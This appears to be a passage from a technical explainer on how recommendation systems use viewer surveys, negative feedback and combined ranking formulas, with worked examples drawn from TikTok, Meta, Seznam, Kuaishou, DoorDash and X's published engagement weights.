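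That second jump is impressive but probably imprecise, because the quarter least likely to answer can't have supplied many answers to test on. Calibration remained poor in places. For the same quarter, the model's predictions of complaints about sexual content were 74% too low before weighting and still 46% too low after.

Weighting also can't correct for differences that the submission model doesn't capture. If reluctant users answer mainly when a video has annoyed them, the 40% in the example is too low, and each of those answers counts ten times as much as a keen user's. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people answer at random. If a fifth of people picked "yes" or "no" by coin toss, a video that satisfies 90% of viewers would score 82%, while one that satisfies 50% would still score 50%. The videos would stay in the same order, but the gap between their scores would shrink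 by a fifth.

Even so, the predictions were useful in the feed. TikTok multiplies each predicted answer by a weight and adds it to the rest of the ranking score. After launch, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, and the share of survey answers in which viewers called a video inappropriate fell by 2.06%.

### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey (UTIS) for Facebook Reels. Each day Meta chooses viewing sessions at random and asks viewers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a video matches their interests. It weights the answers to correct for sampling and non-response and reduces them to match or no match.

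A small model then predicts the class. Its inputs are the main ranking model's predictions of likes, watching and so on, along with new features describing the person's behaviour and the video. It needs little extra computing power because the main model has already done most of the computation.

Meta compares UTIS with the rules it previously used to infer interests. Precision, the share of videos marked as interests that actually were interests, rose from 48.3% to 63.2%. Recall, the share of real interests that the method found, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%, and accuracy rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. These figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched people's interests.

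| Per 1,000 surveyed videos | Old rules | UTIS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked as an interest, correctly | 178 | 260 |
| Marked as an interest, wrongly | 191 | 151 |
| Real interests missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were a weak baseline. Predicting that no video matched a viewer's interests would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were. A model that used only the main ranker's engagement predictions would have been a stronger baseline, but Meta reports no such comparison.

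The live results are more convincing. In A/B tests with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ones fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. The survey gains show that the model can find videos that people rate higher on the question it was trained to predict, which is not quite the same as making people more satisfied. Meta says that retention improved too, but gives no figure and doesn't say how long the tests ran. The accompanying paper's abstract, listed in the 2025 RecSys conference programme under *Wednesday Poster Session*, reports the same kinds of gain without numbers.

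In the final ranking stage, Meta modestly boosts videos with a high predicted match and demotes those with a low one. It also uses the predictions during candidate generation to rebuild each person's interest profile and look for videos that fit it.

### Asking whether people will come back

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, another group at Meta, argue in *Retentive Relevance* (2026) that interest is the wrong thing to ask about. Most surveys ask whether a video was good, they say, but a platform wants to know whether it gave someone a reason to return. They asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform "to view more posts like this". The question draws on the theory of planned behaviour, a psychological theory in which intentions strongly predict what people do.

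They asked this question and two others in 18 countries, putting each to a separate sample of 59,000 to 76,000 respondents. The surveys appeared at random, whether or not people had skipped the video. The researchers then tried to predict who would return to watch videos the next day, first from behaviour and demographics alone and then with one survey answer added.

| Information used | Accuracy | AUC | AUC, people with little history |
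| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No survey | 78.0% | 0.830 | 0.630 |
| "Was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 0.632 |
| Match with interests | 78.2% | 0.838 | 0.635 |
| Likely to return for similar posts | 83.0% | 0.860 | 0.700 |

Only the question about returning made a statistically significant difference. For people with little history, answering "very likely" raised the predicted chance that they would return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

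A five-point rise in accuracy from one answer about one video is surprisingly large, and it may have more to do with the person than with the video. Someone who opens the app every morning might answer "very likely" after almost anything. That answer would help predict whether they visit the next day, but it wouldn't help choose between two videos. The model already includes past activity, which removes some of this effect, but not much for people with little history, the group in which AUC rose most. Asking the same people about several videos would show how much their answers change with the video.

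The comparison also doesn't prove that the other questions are worse for ranking. Meta reports better retention from UTIS, which is trained on the interest question. Answers that don't predict who comes back can still help pick videos that bring people back. To find out which question is best, a platform would have to rank by each one in parallel groups, which neither Meta study did.

For the live test, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict whether a person would give a positive or negative answer about a video, leaving out neutral answers because they made the model worse. Only confident predictions changed the ranking:

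- If the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, the video's score rose by a fixed amount.
- If it was below 0.38, the score fell by β × (0.38 − probability).
- In between, nothing changed.

With an invented boost of 0.05 and β of 0.5, a video at 0.80 would gain 0.05, one at 0.60 would not change, and one at 0.20 would lose 0.09. The team chose the upper threshold so that 80% of the boosted predictions would be right, but accepted 60% for demotions.

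Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, or about three in every 10,000. The margin of error was 0.026 percentage points, so the true effect could be close to zero. Likes rose by 0.17% and skips fell by 0.19%. The clearest changes were in complaints: reported content fell by 1.4% and uses of "not interested" fell by 2.6%. These results suggest the method is better at removing videos people dislike than at giving them reasons to return, which is what the question asks about.

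### When the prediction is engagement again

People's answers predicted return well offline but had only a small effect in the feed because the offline test used the actual answers, while the live system used predictions of them. Many of the inputs to those predictions were engagement forecasts that the ranker already had. Bakhshi and colleagues found that real answers shared little information with any engagement signal. They present this as a reason to ask the question, which it is, but it also makes engagement signals a poor basis for predicting the answer.

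Suppose two people are equally likely to click on celebrity gossip and watch it to the end, but one enjoys it and the other always regrets it. A model that uses only their predicted clicks and watch time will predict the same satisfaction for both, so the feed keeps showing gossip to the person who regrets it. To tell them apart, the model needs other inputs, such as each person's past survey answers or what they have dismissed.

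Developers can easily check for this problem by training a second model on the engagement predictions alone and comparing the two models on answers from people who are not in the training data. If the full model is no better, the survey has only changed how much weight each kind of engagement gets. This may still be useful, since it is a more principled way to set those weights than guessing, but it would be wrong to describe the result as measuring satisfaction.

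At the same 2025 conference, Malani, Zhang and Liu described a way to get more out of a small number of survey answers. They fine-tuned a large language model that can process images and text on those answers, then used it to label many more posts (RecSys lists the abstract). A ranking model learns from both the real and the generated labels. The team reports fewer negative experiences in A/B tests but gives no figures. The generated labels are still guesses, but they can be based on what is in the video as well as on who clicked.

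### What platform staff reported in 2024

The workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up in 2024 brought together 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of those platforms already used surveys about individual items to help rank content. One reported that its predictions of survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers.

A correlation of 0.2 explains only 4% of the variation in answers, but it can still be useful because a ranker picks from many candidates. If predictions and answers both follow normal distributions, the top video of 1,000 by predicted answer would on average get a real answer 0.65 standard deviations above the mean (0.2 × 3.24). Several platforms said the same model worked better for some people and topics than for others, so the predictions can be worthless for some groups despite the overall correlation.

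Participants had found that question wording is a bigger problem than it looks. Asking whether a post angers the reader gets significantly different answers from asking whether it would anger others. On five-point scales, it is hard to get anything except a 4 or a 5, and "worth your time" is too low a bar to separate the good from the very good by much. YouTube once tried to distinguish among high ratings by offering options from "not good" through "extremely good" to "absolutely outstanding". High ratings are also a problem for valued watch time, which becomes little different from ordinary watch time if nearly everyone gives four stars or more.

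Questions about the whole app are less useful for ranking because the answers hardly change. Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its feed, one of the largest changes it has made, increased the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on general well-being. One platform advised that "a narrow scope works".

Later studies mostly support these observations, and the contrast between the three questions in *Retentive Relevance* shows particularly clearly that wording matters. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using survey answers in ranking helped. Some evidence is now public, including the 0.030% rise in sessions at Meta and a rise of about 0.04% in Kuaishou's seven-day retention measure.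 Both figures come from the companies' own tests, which lasted two weeks or less, so neither shows that people stay for months.

### "Not interested" and other refusals

Viewers can also object without waiting for a survey by dismissing a video, marking it "not interested", blocking a channel or reporting it. YouTube lets them delete videos from their watch history, which removes data that recommendations are based on.

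Most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that fewer than 10% of their users use such controls, apart from following accounts. The rest may still be dissatisfied. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts on a Meta service, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them that way. One platform raised the use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find.

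Scarce refusals can still be valuable. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions about 0.5% as often as positive ones. But when it trained a model to predict dislikes from light signals such as the X in the corner of a post, and used that model in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3% and viral inflammatory content fell by 8 to 10%. (How heavily a ranking score should count such predictions is a separate decision.)

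*Learning from Negative User Feedback and Measuring Responsiveness for Sequential Recommenders* (2023) notes that people who give negative feedback expect the system to respond quickly and show them less of the same. Candidate generators tend to respond poorly to this feedback because they are trained mainly on what people liked, so the paper trains them on rejected items too. If the model gives an item a probability p of being recommended, a liked item adds −ln p to the training loss and a rejected one adds −ln(1 − p). A rejected item adds 0.69 at p = 0.5 but only 0.11 at p = 0.1, so training lowers p for rejected items.

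The system still has to work out what the viewer objected to, and a follow-up question can help. When someone says that a video doesn't belong on TikTok, or belongs there only for adults, a second screen asks why, with options such as sexually suggestive, hateful, spammy or uninteresting. The answer helps separate videos that bore this viewer but may suit others from those that are a problem for everybody, such as hateful ones.

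Controls are also easier to manipulate than surveys, because users decide when to press them. Groups sometimes report or block content they want to suppress, and platforms respond by capping the effect of such signals or scoring how trustworthy each reporter is. In a random survey, the platform decides whom to ask, so a hostile group can't all vote on the same video. Surveys can also check whether "not interested" clicks fell because recommendations improved or because people gave up on the button.

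### Satisfied by something false

Viewers often rate bad content poorly in surveys. When Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" survey question to its ranking of political posts in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, according to Cunningham and colleagues. YouTube says that in its surveys, only a very small portion of viewers find "borderline" videos satisfying.

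Viewers who like flat-earth videos are a problem for satisfaction models. An average rating across all viewers would push such a video down, but a ranking system predicts each person's answer separately. As its satisfaction model improves, the system will more reliably find the few people who would give the video five stars and show it to them.

YouTube handles borderline videos separately from its satisfaction score. Human evaluators judge whether videos are inaccurate, deceptive or potentially harmful, and a model extends their judgements to the whole catalogue. The system then demotes videos classed as borderline, even if a particular viewer would enjoy them. After the policy began in 2019, US watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people didn't subscribe to fell by 70%.

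Facebook tried putting the judgement into the survey by asking whether a post was "good for the world". Former employees say the company chose this question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can test wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a controversial demotion. Users may accept a demotion more readily if it appears to come from other users, but the company still decides what to demote when it picks the question. A published quality rule makes that decision easier to see and challenge, and leaves the survey to measure what viewers thought.

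## Combining the predictions into one score

A prediction has almost no effect on the order until it enters the ranking score. *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this on product search at the delivery company DoorDash, where a model predicts clicks, additions to the basket, purchases and relevance, meaning how well a product matches the query. When the model predicted relevance but the score left it out, relevance NDCG rose only from 0.812 to 0.823. Ranking by the relevance prediction alone reached 0.962, which is a ceiling because no shop would rank that way. DoorDash's new ranker uses a weighted sum of all four predictions, and in a three-week live test it raised the add-to-cart rate by 1.16% and the purchase rate by 1.10%.

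Engineers call this step scalarisation, turning several objectives into one number. It takes a formula as well as a set of weights.

### Four videos under four formulas

In this invented example, c is the predicted CTR, t is the predicted watch time per click in minutes, and s is the chance that someone who clicked would say they were satisfied.

| Video | c | t | s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prank | 12% | 2 | 15% |
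| Lecture | 0.5% | 40 | 60% |
| Lesson | 5% | 5 | 95% |
| Highlights | 6% | 6 | 65% |

| Formula | Prank | Lecture | Lesson | Highlights | Order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weighted sum: 10c + 0.05t + s | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.70 | 1.55 | Lecture, lesson, highlights, prank |
| Product of powers: c × √t × s | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.106 | 0.096 | Lesson, highlights, prank, lecture |
| Chain: c × (t + 10s − 5) | −0.18 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.45 | Lesson, highlights, lecture, prank |
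| Average rank on c, t and s (lower is better) | 3.00 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 2.00 | Highlights, lesson, lecture, prank |

No two orders match, and the lecture comes first under one formula and last under another.

### The weighted sum

The weighted sum, Σ wᵢpᵢ, weighs predictions against each other at a fixed rate. With the weights above, one percentage point of CTR is always worth ten points of satisfaction, whatever the CTR is. A strong prediction can therefore make up for a very weak one. The lecture gets 2.0 of its 2.65 points from its 40 minutes, although only one person in 200 clicks on it. Over 1,000 impressions it would be watched for 200 minutes in total, less than any of the other three.

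The problem here comes more from the inputs than from the addition. Watch time per click and satisfaction are predicted only for people who click, but the sum counts them as if everyone clicked. A weighted sum works better when every prediction covers the same event, such as the chance of a like per impression and the chance of a share per impression. It is then easy to explain, still works when a prediction is zero, and can subtract points for a likely complaint, but it needs calibrated predictions.

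### The product of powers

In the product of powers, Π pᵢ^aᵢ, raising a prediction with exponent a by 1% raises the score by about a%. The square root in the example is an exponent of ½, so a video needs four times the watch time to double its score. One very low prediction can give an item a low score overall, as happens to the lecture. The product therefore suits a service that wants every recommended item to be at least decent on every measure.

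A product also preserves the order of items when the model predicts half the true CTR for every item, because every score shrinks by the same factor. Errors on tiny predictions are more dangerous, because predicting 0.2% when the true probability is 0.1% doubles the item's score (at an exponent of 1). A product can't subtract points for a bad outcome, but it can include the factor (1 − p)^a, where p is the predicted probability of that outcome. With a = 50, a 1% chance that the viewer hides the video cuts its score by 39%.

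Sorting by a product gives the same order as sorting by its logarithm, which is a weighted sum of the logarithms of the predictions. *xMTF* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists a variant that adds a small constant β to each prediction before taking the logarithm. The prank's CTR is 24 times the lecture's, but adding β = 0.05 to both reduces the ratio to 0.17 ÷ 0.055, or about 3. A low prediction therefore still lowers an item's score but no longer determines the ranking by itself.

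The Czech web company Seznam tested multiplying predictions together in the video box on its home page. Florian, Drdák and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Models for Better User Satisfaction in Video Recommendation*, first tried ranking by predicted watch time alone, using models trained only on videos people had clicked. Compared with ranking by click probability, the best of these models recommended videos four times as long, but views fell by 69% and total watch time fell by 23%.

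They then ranked by c^α × t^(1−α), where α = 1 means clicks alone.

| α | CTR | Video views | Total watch time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | −3% | −15% | +33% |
| 0.6 | −28% | −44% | +28% |
| 0.4 | −45% | −60% | +15% |
| 0.2 | −56% | −70% | −5% |

With α = 0.5, the order is the same as for c × t, the expected watch time per impression, so with perfect predictions a value near 0.5 should have produced the most watch time. The best value tested was 0.8, at which doubling the CTR makes up for a 16-fold fall in watch time (2 to the power 0.8 ÷ 0.2). Poor watch-time predictions would explain this, since a noisy prediction should get a smaller exponent, but the data are too limited to call this a best guess.

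When Seznam repeated the test in another period, α = 0.8 raised watch time by 26% but lowered CTR by 8% and views by 18%. A second formula, t^(c^β), did about as well. With β = 0.7, it raised watch time by 28% and lowered views by 21%. A drawback of this formula is that it depends on the unit of time. If time is measured in minutes, a video with an expected watch time of half a minute scores lower as its CTR rises. The experiments are mainly of historical interest because they used linear models to choose among about 700 videos and did not ask viewers whether they were more satisfied. Florian and colleagues note that YouTube's 2019 ranker also multiplied its predictions, using weights that engineers tuned by hand.

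### The chain

A chain multiplies the probability of a click by the value of what follows. In the example, a click is worth the minutes watched, plus 5 if the viewer is satisfied or minus 5 if not, which gives an expected value of t + 10s − 5. A click on the prank is worth 2 + 1.5 − 5 = −1.5 minutes, so its high CTR lowers its score, whereas under the product of powers a higher CTR always raises the score.

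Multiplying out the brackets gives

c × (t + 10s − 5) = ct + 10cs − 5c

This is again a weighted sum, but of watch time, satisfied clicks and clicks, each measured per impression. The weight on clicks is negative because a click leaves the viewer worse off unless watch time or satisfaction follows. The chain is the natural choice when one behaviour has to happen before another and the designers can express the outcomes in a common unit.

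Shops multiply predictions for a longer series of steps. The probability that someone buys a product they have been shown is the probability of a click times the probability of buying after a click. *Residual Multi-Task Learner for Applied Ranking* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a click rate of 8.4% and a purchase rate after a click of 2.57% in training data from Shopee, an online marketplace, so about 0.22% of impressions led to a purchase.

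The probability of a purchase after a click is hard to learn, because the model trains only on products that people clicked but then has to score all the others. Fu and colleagues got better results by predicting click-and-purchase directly. They also found that adding their click and purchase scores consistently worked better than multiplying them. This may be partly because click-and-purchase already includes the click, so multiplying it by the click score counts the click twice.

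Cao and colleagues claim that any suitable increasing formula amounts to a sum of separate functions, one for each prediction. That is true of weighted sums and products of powers, but not always of chains. Suppose a chain multiplies CTR by the value of a click, t + 10s, where t is minutes watched and s is the share of viewers who are satisfied. One video has a CTR of 10% and is watched for 8 minutes, and another has a CTR of 20% and is watched for 3 minutes. If neither satisfies anyone, the first scores 0.8 and the second 0.6. If both satisfy everyone, the first scores 1.8 and the second 2.6. In a sum of separate functions, the same change in satisfaction would add the same amount to both scores, so it could never reverse their order.

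### Merging ranks

The last option uses only the positions of the items, not the sizes of the predictions. *ViLLA-MMBench* (2025), a benchmark for film recommendation, merges the lists of several recommenders in four ways. The simplest is average rank. The Borda count, which gives an item more points the higher it ranks on each list, produces the same order, and a weighted version lets some lists count for more. Reciprocal-rank fusion adds up 1 ÷ (k + rank) across the lists, usually with k = 60. On the four videos it gives the same result as average rank, but with k = 0 a first place would count so heavily that the lesson would win.

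The highlights win on average rank because they come second on all three measures. Merging ranks is useful when the predictions come from separate models with uncalibrated scales, because stretching a scale doesn't change the ranks. However, it ignores the size of each lead. The lecture's 40 minutes against the highlights' 6 are worth one place, the same as the highlights' 6 minutes against the lesson's 5.

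An item's rank also depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose two more videos arrive, each with a CTR of 1%, 3 minutes per click and 80% satisfaction. Neither ranks near the top overall, but together they push the highlights from second to fourth on satisfaction, which moves the lesson into first place overall. A score that depends on one item alone avoids this and is easier to reuse. X, formerly Twitter, can keep scored posts for three minutes and serve them again because no post's model score depends on the other candidates, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an engineer's walkthrough of the company's code.

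### Reading a weight: the case of X

X ranks its "For You" feed with a weighted sum and published the weights on 13 August 2026 (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ["A copied link is worth 40 times a like"]). According to Business Insider's reading of the code, relayed in Social Media Today's *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (2026), a like has a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply about 5, a copied link about 20, "not interested" −43 and a report −234. The code walkthrough gives matching figures for likes, replies, copied links and reports.

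The table scores two posts with these weights. The predicted chances are invented, and the real formula has about sixty terms.

| Action | Weight | Holiday photo: chance | Points | Political jibe: chance | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 0.025 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Copied link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 0.1% | 0.020 |
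| Not interested | −43 | 0.1% | −0.043 | 0.2% | −0.086 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.02% | −0.047 |
| Total | | | 0.060 | | 0.067 |

The jibe ranks above the photo because of replies, which add 0.125 more to its score than to the photo's. Reports have a weight 47 times as large as replies, but they lower the jibe's score by only 0.045 relative to the photo's. Copied links have the largest positive weight in the table but don't affect the order, because both posts are equally likely to have their links copied.

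*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that X's weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, and that the formula doesn't count past likes or reports. Many people missed this after the release, so they divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights also allow for how common an action is, since a rare one needs a large multiplier to have much effect on the score.

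Likes and follows on Kuaishou show how large that effect is. Fu and colleagues used a dataset of 945,000 impressions from the app, with about 21,000 likes, 2,800 comments and 1,100 follows. If all three had a weight of 1, likes would add 0.022 to the average score and follows 0.0012. Follows would need a weight of 19 to add as much as likes. That weight would compensate for how rare follows are without measuring whether they are more valuable.

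Conversely, a small weight can matter if the quantity it multiplies is large. X gives 0.004 points for each second it predicts someone will spend on a post. Ten predicted seconds add 0.04 points, as much as an 8% chance of a like.

Even a large average contribution may not affect the order, which depends on differences between candidates. In the same data, a little over half of the impressions led to what Kuaishou counts as a valid view. With a weight of 1, views would supply about 96% of the combined average from views and likes. But suppose that, among the candidates for one request, predicted views have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and predicted likes 2 points. Likes then influence the order twice as much. A more useful figure than the weight is therefore

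influence = weight × standard deviation of the prediction among the candidates for one request

Differences between people don't count here, because the system never sorts one person's candidates against another's.

X then adjusts the sum. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, which would reduce the jibe to 0.050 and put the photo first. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third about 44%. If a post's negative predictions outweigh its positive ones, X maps the score to a narrow range just above zero. Multiplying by 0.75 therefore lowers the score, whereas it would have raised a negative one.

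For original posts between people who follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20. The photo would then score 0.135. The bonus depends on the predicted probability of a reply, so a friend's post that nobody is likely to answer gains little.

### How long published weights stay true

The August weights have already changed. Mick, who tracks each release with the help of an AI model in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, found in early December 2026 that the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 in several steps. If the other weights in the table are unchanged, the photo now scores 0.068 and the jibe 0.050, which reverses their order.

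Mick also found that X labels some posts as fishing for replies and, according to X's own description, doesn't count predicted replies for them. Without the points for predicted replies, the jibe's score would fall to −0.083 under the August weights. One switch for this rule is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be in use.

Twitter first published its weights in 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first time a major platform had released its engagement formula. Twitter stored the weights separately from the code and changed them often, and had already revised them once by the time he wrote. PostEverywhere, a marketing company, lists the 2023 weights as 0.5 for a like, 75 for a reply that the author engaged with, and −369 for a report. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency,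 researchers say* (2026) puts a plain reply at 27 reposts, while later tables give 13.5. The early revision may explain this difference.

X withheld the weights from its January 2026 release "for security reasons", Engadget reports. The code it released in May still contained a weighted sum, with 22 actions according to Machine Learning At Scale, but helloai notes that the numbers were still missing. Advice pages used the old weights instead. In January, PiunikaWeb (2026) told readers that one reply they answered was worth roughly 150 likes. In May, OpenTweet used the 2023 table to argue that four answered replies beat 100 likes, although it said on the same page that the current weights weren't public. That comparison is out of date, and it also treats the weights as points for actions that have happened rather than predicted ones. It helps to give the date of the release when quoting X's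 weights.

Researchers disagree about how much such releases reveal. John Thickstun of Cornell told Engadget that the January code was "redacted" and gave only a pretense of transparency, and Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz pointed out that nobody could run it without the trained model. The August release addresses part of this criticism, since it included the weights and, according to Antipov, the prediction model, Phoenix. Narayanan thought the weights were the most important thing Twitter revealed in 2023, because they show what the company rewards. But he also warned against treating a tweet's score as a measure of its reach. At the time, Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by 2 to 4, but their audience might have grown by more or less than that, depending on how readers responded and what the system learned from them.

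### Signals that overlap or conflict

Each weight in a sum is easy to interpret if the predictions are independent, but at Kuaishou's shop they were not. Clicking a product on the shop's homepage opens the product's page, and swiping down leads to a full-screen feed of similar products. *STCRank* (Xia, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes ranking that feed by a weighted sum of three predictions: that the person will look at a product for some time, buy it, or swipe on to the next one.

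The shop originally counted a view as a success after 25 seconds, but people who look that long are often about to buy, so the view prediction partly repeated the purchase prediction. Lowering the threshold to 5 seconds raised product-page views by 4.87% and purchases by 1.90%. A threshold of 2 seconds raised views by 8.99% but lowered purchases by 0.49%, presumably because such a short look is weak evidence of interest.

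The engineers added a swipe prediction directly, expecting it to keep people browsing, but it raised page views by only 0.51% and cut purchases by 3.22%. This conflict between swiping and buying came from the training labels. After buying something, 61.3% of people left at once, compared with 19.7% of those who hadn't bought, so the model learned that the products people buy are the ones that stop them swiping.

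These two rates show how the swipe prediction undermines the purchase weight. If products differ only in their chance of purchase, v, the expected swipe rate is

0.387v + 0.803(1 − v) = 0.803 − 0.416v

Each unit of weight on swiping therefore reduces the effective weight on purchases by 0.416. If the swipe weight were more than about 2.4 times the purchase weight, the system would rank products higher the less often people buy them, even though both weights are positive.

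Kuaishou's engineers corrected the labels without changing the formula. They dropped every case in which someone bought and then left, so that it counted neither for nor against swiping. For a product that 10% of people buy, this raises the expected swipe rate from 76.1% to 81.1%, slightly above the 80.3% for one that nobody buys. They also trained only on the first product in each feed, because later positions contain too few exits to learn from. That step alone reduced purchases by 5.95%, plausibly because it made the swipe prediction sharper while the conflict between buying and swiping was still in it.

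With both changes, views rose by 3.60% and purchases by 0.42%. Xia and colleagues give these figures in two tables with different baselines. The baseline is a feed without swipe prediction in one table and the previous, failed version in the other. If the second baseline is correct, purchases were still nearly 9% below where they began. The first is more likely, since the shop kept the swipe prediction.

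The homepage score combines two of the forms. It adds the chance of an immediate purchase to a second term, which multiplies the chances of a click, of swiping into the feed after the click, and of then buying something there. The second term raises the scores of products likely to lead to a purchase later in the visit, and adding it increased purchases in the feed by 2.66%.

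## Setting the weights

After settling on a formula, a team has to choose the weights in it. Each set of weights produces a ranking policy, a rule that determines what every visitor sees, so the team can compare sets of weights by comparing the totals their policies produce.

### Five policies and the Pareto front

Suppose a team has tested five policies. The table shows each policy's clicks and satisfied minutes (minutes viewers judged worth their time) per 1,000 impressions. The last three columns score each policy with a weight of 1 on a satisfied minute and 10, 5 or 1 on a click. The numbers are invented, and the best score in each column is in bold.

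| Policy | Clicks | Satisfied minutes | On the Pareto front? | Click = 10 | Click = 5 | Click = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 | 100 | Yes | **900** | 500 | 180 |
| 2 | 70 | 180 | Yes | 880 | **530** | 250 |
| 3 | 55 | 200 | Yes | 750 | 475 | 255 |
| 4 | 40 | 240 | Yes | 640 | 440 | **280** |
| 5 | 50 | 170 | No (dominated) | 670 | 420 | 220 |

Policies 2 and 3 both dominate policy 5, meaning they beat it on both clicks and satisfaction, so nobody who values those two measures would choose it. The other four policies make up the Pareto front. Switching from any of them to another improves one measure and worsens the other.

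Only the ratio of the weights matters, so a single number describes them: how many satisfied minutes a click is worth. Above 8 minutes per click, the weighted sum selects policy 1. Between 2 and 8 it selects policy 2, and below 2 it selects policy 4. (A ranking system scores items, not policies. But if it fills a single slot with the highest-scoring item at every request, it also gets the highest weighted total over all requests, provided its predictions are right.)

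No choice of weights selects policy 3. It gets 20 more minutes but 15 fewer clicks than policy 2, so it scores higher than policy 2 only if a click is worth less than 1.33 minutes. But it gets 40 fewer minutes and only 15 more clicks than policy 4, so to score higher than policy 4 as well, it would need a click to be worth more than 2.67 minutes. A team that wants about 55 clicks therefore can't get them by adjusting the weight by hand, because clicks drop from 70 to 40 as the weight on clicks falls below 2.

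The team could toss a coin at each request and use policy 2 for heads and policy 4 for tails. On average this gives 55 clicks and 210 satisfied minutes, 10 minutes more than policy 3. Mixing can beat any policy in a dent in the front, as long as the team cares about averages. It doesn't help if every visit has to meet some standard.

Wide gaps should also be uncommon on a large platform, because a policy there consists of millions of separate decisions, and changing some of them usually produces a policy between 2 and 4. Jeunen, Mandav and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning*, give the general condition: a weighted sum can reach every point on the front if the front is convex, meaning it has no dents. They add that this doesn't determine where on the front a business should be.

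### A floor under clicks

It is often easier to say how many clicks a company can afford to lose than to say what a click is worth. The team can then maximise satisfied minutes while keeping clicks above a floor. Let M be a policy's satisfied minutes, C its clicks and F the floor:

maximise M subject to C ≥ F

The standard method adds the surplus of clicks to the objective, multiplied by a number λ that is zero or more, known as the Lagrange multiplier:

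L = M + λ(C − F)

The term λF is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest L also has the highest M + λC. That is a weighted sum in which λ is the weight on clicks. Suppose the winner has M* minutes and exactly F clicks. Every other policy then satisfies M + λC ≤ M* + λF, or

M ≤ M* − λ(C − F)

If the other policy also meets the floor, C − F can't be negative, so M can't exceed M*. Maximizing the weighted sum therefore solves the constrained problem, and all that remains is to find the λ at which clicks equal the floor.

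Suppose a homepage gets four kinds of visit, with 1,000 impressions each. For each kind, the system can show either a clickable video or a more satisfying one.

| Visit | Clickable video | Satisfying video | Clicks lost by switching | Minutes gained | Minutes per lost click |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morning | 80 clicks, 150 min | 60 clicks, 250 min | 20 | 100 | 5 |
| Lunchtime | 70 clicks, 180 min | 50 clicks, 240 min | 20 | 60 | 3 |
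| Evening | 90 clicks, 200 min | 50 clicks, 280 min | 40 | 80 | 2 |
| Night | 60 clicks, 120 min | 30 clicks, 150 min | 30 | 30 | 1 |

Showing the clickable video every time gives 300 clicks and 650 satisfied minutes. If the floor is 240 clicks, the team can give up 60 and should do so where each lost click adds the most satisfied minutes. It switches all the morning and lunchtime visits to the other video, which loses 40 clicks, and half of the evening visits, which loses the other 20. Satisfied minutes rise to 650 + 100 + 60 + 40 = 850.

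The multiplier is 2 satisfied minutes per click, the exchange rate for the evening visits, where the spare clicks ran out. With a weight of 2 on clicks, the two evening videos tie at 380 points (90 × 2 + 200 for the clickable one and 50 × 2 + 280 for the satisfying one). The satisfying video scores higher in the morning and at lunchtime, and the clickable one scores higher at night. The multiplier is also the number of satisfied minutes lost when the floor rises by one click, so raising it from 240 clicks to 241 would lose 2 satisfied minutes.

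A floor of 290 clicks would let the system give up only 10 clicks, all on morning visits, and the multiplier λ would be 5. A manager who sets that floor has valued a click at 5 satisfied minutes, perhaps without realising it, so λ is worth reporting alongside the floor. If clicks fall for an unrelated reason, such as an influx of new visitors, a fixed floor can raise λ and make the system give up more satisfied minutes for each click. Setting the floor relative to a control group avoids this.

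Deepak Agarwal and colleagues at Yahoo brought this approach to recommendation in *Click shaping to optimize multiple objectives* (2011). They treated the time and revenue that follow a click as objectives or constraints. Their first version made one plan for each of a few groups of users. *Personalized click shaping through lagrangian duality for online recommendation* (2012) made a plan for each user and did significantly better on logged data. The multipliers are the same for everyone, so a system can compute them in advance and combine them with its predictions for each user when that user visits.

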